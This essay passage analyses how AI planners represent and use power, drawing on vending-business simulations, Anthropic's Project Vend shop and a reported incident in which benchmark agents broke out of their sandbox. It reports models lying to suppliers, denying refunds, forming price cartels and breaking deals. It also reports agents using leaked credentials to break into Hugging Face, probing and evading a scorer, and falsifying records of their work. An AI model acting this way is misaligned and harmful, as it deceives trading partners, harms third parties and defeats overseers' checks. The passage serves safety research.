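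*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives a simple proof that dividing work among roles can leave the probabilities of a system's outputs unchanged. The proof assumes that every role uses the same model with the same settings, and that each step works from the same visible history. It compares this team with one model in a single conversation that receives the next role's instructions at each step. At the first step, both systems continue the same text with the same model, so any given message has the same probability in both. The same holds at each later step, given the same messages so far, so the two systems produce any given transcript with the same probability.

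The proof depends on the shared history, so developers can still make a real difference by hiding a document from the planner, such as one that says who owns the isotope reactor. But they can't use the prompt to remove what the model learned in training about exclusive contracts, or about what happens to a programme when its funder cancels it. Carlsmith's point about internet text applies to these planners, which already represent power in general, whether or not dividing up tasks requires it.

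A developer who wanted a less knowledgeable planner could use an ordinary program, as Jwalapuram and colleagues did, or train a narrow model. A weaker language model is another option, and it might not reduce performance much. Kim and colleagues found that in web research, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong subagents scored 42%, while a team of strong models scored 32%. With models from OpenAI and Google, similar mixtures did worse than all-strong teams. But even Anthropic's weak orchestrator was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can still reason about money and its uses.

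Using one model throughout also makes it harder to get independent criticism. In one of the automatic designs that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined, agents running on GPT-5 agreed unanimously and immediately in more than 90% of cases. Accuracy was 53.4% when the agents had expert roles and 54.4% when they were all called assistants. Quick agreement is harmless when everyone is right, but the expert roles don't seem to have added much of the variety that Drexler wants from critics.

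We can't tell from these comparisons whether the planner uses what it knows about power, because the financial, Minecraft and software tasks offer no way to win a larger budget or prevent a cancellation. A planner that would take such a chance could get the same score as one that would ignore it. For the same reason, we can't tell from the scores whether a planner has aims of its own.

A test for use would have to give the orchestrator such a chance. One way is to make the funder in the earlier example gradually more generous and check whether the plan changes.

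## How current AI systems behave when given open-ended goals

Running a shop offers chances that those tasks lacked, such as pressing suppliers for better terms, refusing refunds or agreeing on prices with the shop next door. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, simulates this kind of work in Vending-Bench, where a language model runs a vending machine business. The second version lasts a simulated year, and the model is scored only on its final bank balance. No balance counts as enough, so the goal is open-ended apart from the time limit.

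### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, the model runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It searches the internet for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It can also leave itself notes and reminders, which it needs because the software trims its working text to about 69,000 tokens. Sales vary with the weather and season, some suppliers don't deliver what they promised, and customers ask for refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports that the published score averages five runs.

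The same model plans and acts, so the test can't isolate a planner. But the test meets both conditions from the funding example, because the model can change its own resources and its score depends on results up to a year ahead. If the arithmetic in that example was right, a model that runs the shop well should take into account who can supply it with money or goods.

The website Claude World quotes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 telling a supplier in a simulation that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". The model was also buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier, but the price fell by 40%. It also cited rival quotes for chips that appear nowhere in the simulation. In its end-of-year notes, it listed refusing refunds among the strategies that had worked.

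Balances have risen quickly. Futurism reported averages of just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Opus 4.6. TechFeed reported that Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard in July 2026 with $11,182. But Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, more than five times what Opus 5 earned. Misleading suppliers is one way to increase profit, and the models are evidently missing several more profitable ones.

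### Rivals on the same street

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement there and recruited all three of its rivals.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the plan most similar to buying up the isotope. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It wrote that it saw a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor was quoting a lower price. In the Arena, against Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations,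 it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In a July 2026 round of the Arena, a simulated vending competition, Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others. Both articles report that Opus 5 won with $11,182, but TechFeed's more detailed figures attribute that sum to the test without rivals. In TechFeed's Arena results, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

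Breaking a price agreement requires some prediction of how rivals will respond. Suppose three vending machines agree to charge at least $2.50 for a drink, and then one charges $2.40. That machine takes most of the customers while the others keep to the agreement, but gains almost no extra customers if they cut their prices the same afternoon. A model that proposes the agreement and then undercuts it acts as though it expects the others to respond slowly.

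Models don't seem to need deception to do well, though. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models, and Andon Labs found none of their deceptive or power-seeking tactics, but it also made less money. The models in both comparisons differ in many other ways, so these results can't settle how much honesty reduces earnings.

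A model that behaves better may still represent just as much about power and stakes. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes the model as more aligned than its predecessors and "scared of getting caught". If that description is roughly right, Opus 4.8 avoided some tricks because it reasoned about who might check. That requires representing who has power over it, which is close to the shutdown half of Carlsmith's test.

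Andon Labs asked the models for the highest balance, and controlling a rival's supplies is one way to get it, so this behavior doesn't imply that the models have aims of their own. The transcripts do bear on whether a planner uses what it represents about power, and Fable 5 appears to do so.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

Andon Labs has also tried this with real shops. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents. The best known is Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. The prompt, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told the model that it owned the machine and that "your task is to generate profits from it". Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message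 customers on Slack.

Claudius lost money. The Decoder reported that it sold goods below cost and gave too many discounts. Tungsten cubes were among its worst deals. Claudius controlled the prices and could see what it had paid, so it had the means to refuse discounts, but it mostly granted them. A planner that models power would notice that customers asking for discounts want something from it and that it can refuse.

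For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It added customer records, better search, reminders and a way to take payment before ordering. It also added an AI manager called Seymour Cash to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. The manager approved strategies and had a tool for setting objectives and key results. A third agent handled merchandise. The second phase therefore had the kind of planner this dispute is about, with a worker under it, an open-ended goal and real customers.

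The business grew to three cities and mostly stopped losing money. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI* reports that discounts fell by about 80% after the manager arrived. It also reports one day's revenue of $408.75, more than double the target, but progress of only $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. A Russian summary, *Project Vend*, says that set procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from the manager, which acted as the shop's planner. However, IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the new model, tools and roles arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects.

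The agents had a poor understanding of their own position. During a vote on the manager's name, Claudius confused choosing a name with electing a manager, and an employee nearly got the job before people stepped in. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius suggested messaging the unknown thieves to demand payment. It then offered the person who reported it a job as a guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

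In another shop, in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, Claudius received a forged document in which the company's board suspended the manager agent's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it on, the two agents discussed it, and the manager accepted it. Everything in the shop became free. The models behind these agents can explain what a board is and how people forge documents, but the manager didn't use that knowledge to check who was entitled to remove it. The planner therefore seems to have represented power but failed to use the representation.

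### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case so far began with tasks that look bounded and that fit Drexler's definition of a service. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a given program through a given weakness. Each agent had one target, one permitted method and a limit on how much it could reason, and it was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. To succeed, it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

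About 1,200 of these agents found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the episode for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents found leaked credentials, used them to get into Hugging Face's systems and shared what they found.

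Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in.

Drexler's case for bounded tasks relies on extra resources becoming useless at some point, but when the task is impossible, they never do. An agent that can't reach the flag by the permitted method and has millions of tokens left can always find some use for another computer or another password. A limit on the outcome works only if the agent can achieve that outcome, or will stop and report that it can't.

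Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But their instructions said they would fail if they didn't use the required method, and the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts to check. After that, they mostly tried to get past this scorer by finding out how it worked, swapping their targets for easier ones and falsifying the record of what they had done.

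Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons that appeared. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
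| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Nobody had time to check the labels closely, but the first row fits the messages. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) also gives the scorer as the most common reason.

The agents feared a check that didn't exist. OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which looked only at the flag, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that OpenAI called the episode a failed metagame. The agents had a detailed model of who decided their success and how, but it was wrong on the main point. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires a reasonably accurate model, so they arguably fell short of it here. Evidently, a planner can do damage in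 pursuit of power even when its model of power is wrong.

### Workers without a planner

The main message board began when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 asked for ideas about its impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent joined with the same task and a much larger budget, and PHASEONE10841 gave it its notes. The second agent started assigning work, although OpenAI hadn't appointed a planner. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

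It didn't direct the attack, though. It sent a few related assignments and seems to have stopped pursuing this when they turned up nothing about the target programs. Other agents found the credentials and the way in, and coordinated the rest. As the table shows, only a quarter of the agents cited another agent's assignment as a reason. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined quickly.

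Ngo worried about the overseer, but here the workers combined their own efforts, and several of them became overseers. Preventing the planner from modeling power wouldn't have helped, because any worker whose results are scored can benefit from understanding the scorer. Suppose the foundation's laboratory service must test 300 compounds by Friday and ten of them dissolve the equipment. If nobody has trained the service to report the failure, it might look into how closely the foundation checks the results, even if it knows nothing about the $50 million.

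OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one earlier task, an agent had to rebuild software by testing inputs on a hidden copy. It found a way to read the copy, submitted it and received full reward, which made similar tricks more likely. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and suspects that this habit spread to unofficial channels. Submitting the hidden copy is the kind of reward hack that MONA is meant to prevent, and the problem applies to workers as much as to planners.

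The agents also considered how to allocate their reasoning budgets. Coordinators told recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could end those agents' runs. One agent considered a risky experiment on the scorer but dropped it, writing that it would help in under 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 10%. Another agent with a large budget hesitated to end its run early, but agreed because it expected to be disqualified anyway. Staying in operation is a standard instrumental subgoal, but these agents gave it up fairly readily once they saw little chance of a passing score.

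It is unclear whether the agents had aims of their own. Each agent was trying to get a high score, which explains why it tried to get past the scorer. That doesn't explain as well why agents helped strangers with other tasks, at some risk to their own. One agent wrote that setting a trap for the scorer would be altruistic because the agent wouldn't be running when the result came in. Nobody had assigned it that outcome. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents may have taken messages from their peers as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher told them that training to collaborate could explain the behavior. Either could be true, but a habit that training produced can still work as an aim. This behavior is closer to the third question about the planner than anything in the vending tests, and it came from workers.

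The agents also sometimes managed each other badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another predicted a wave of system resets from very little data, and others prepared for it, but it never came. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent apparently took the error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

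Not every agent joined the attack. One described it as malicious activity and stayed away. Another asked the board for consent to email a researcher under false pretences, and the agents then dropped the idea. OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and system prompt it uses for customers, and attempts to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and the customer software may change more than the model's instructions. But the model's training was the same in both conditions, so much of the difference probably comes from how it used its knowledge.

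### What a transcript can show

The vending results come from a simulated market that rewards only money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that they don't prove Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. A model may treat the simulation as a game, just as people who would never cheat a supplier will bluff at poker. In the real shop, the agent had the opposite fault and gave its stock away, but it ran on older models, so the two results can't be compared directly.

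OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is partly convincing, since the model responsible for about 95% of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But OpenAI also reports that its agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues mention similar boards in incidents at other companies. Single incidents show that something can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

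The transcripts are an imperfect record. At least 96 of them contain actions whose results the agents had faked, apparently as small tests. Most transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research prototype. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

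The words in even a complete and honest transcript may have little to do with what produced the decision. Fable 5's sentence about controlling the supply chain might describe the calculation behind its plan, or it might be the sort of thing people often write in business documents after deciding to sell wholesale. A search of transcripts can just as easily miss a real calculation, because a model can take a rival's weakness into account without writing about it.

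Changing the facts would distinguish these cases better than reading more transcripts, as a false map with a second port would have done for the shipping company. Andon Labs could rerun the simulation with a competitor who has three cheaper suppliers and so can't be made dependent on anybody. If Fable 5 dropped the plan, the competitor's dependence helped produce it. If Fable 5 made the same offer and wrote the same sentence about control, that sentence probably had no bearing on the offer.
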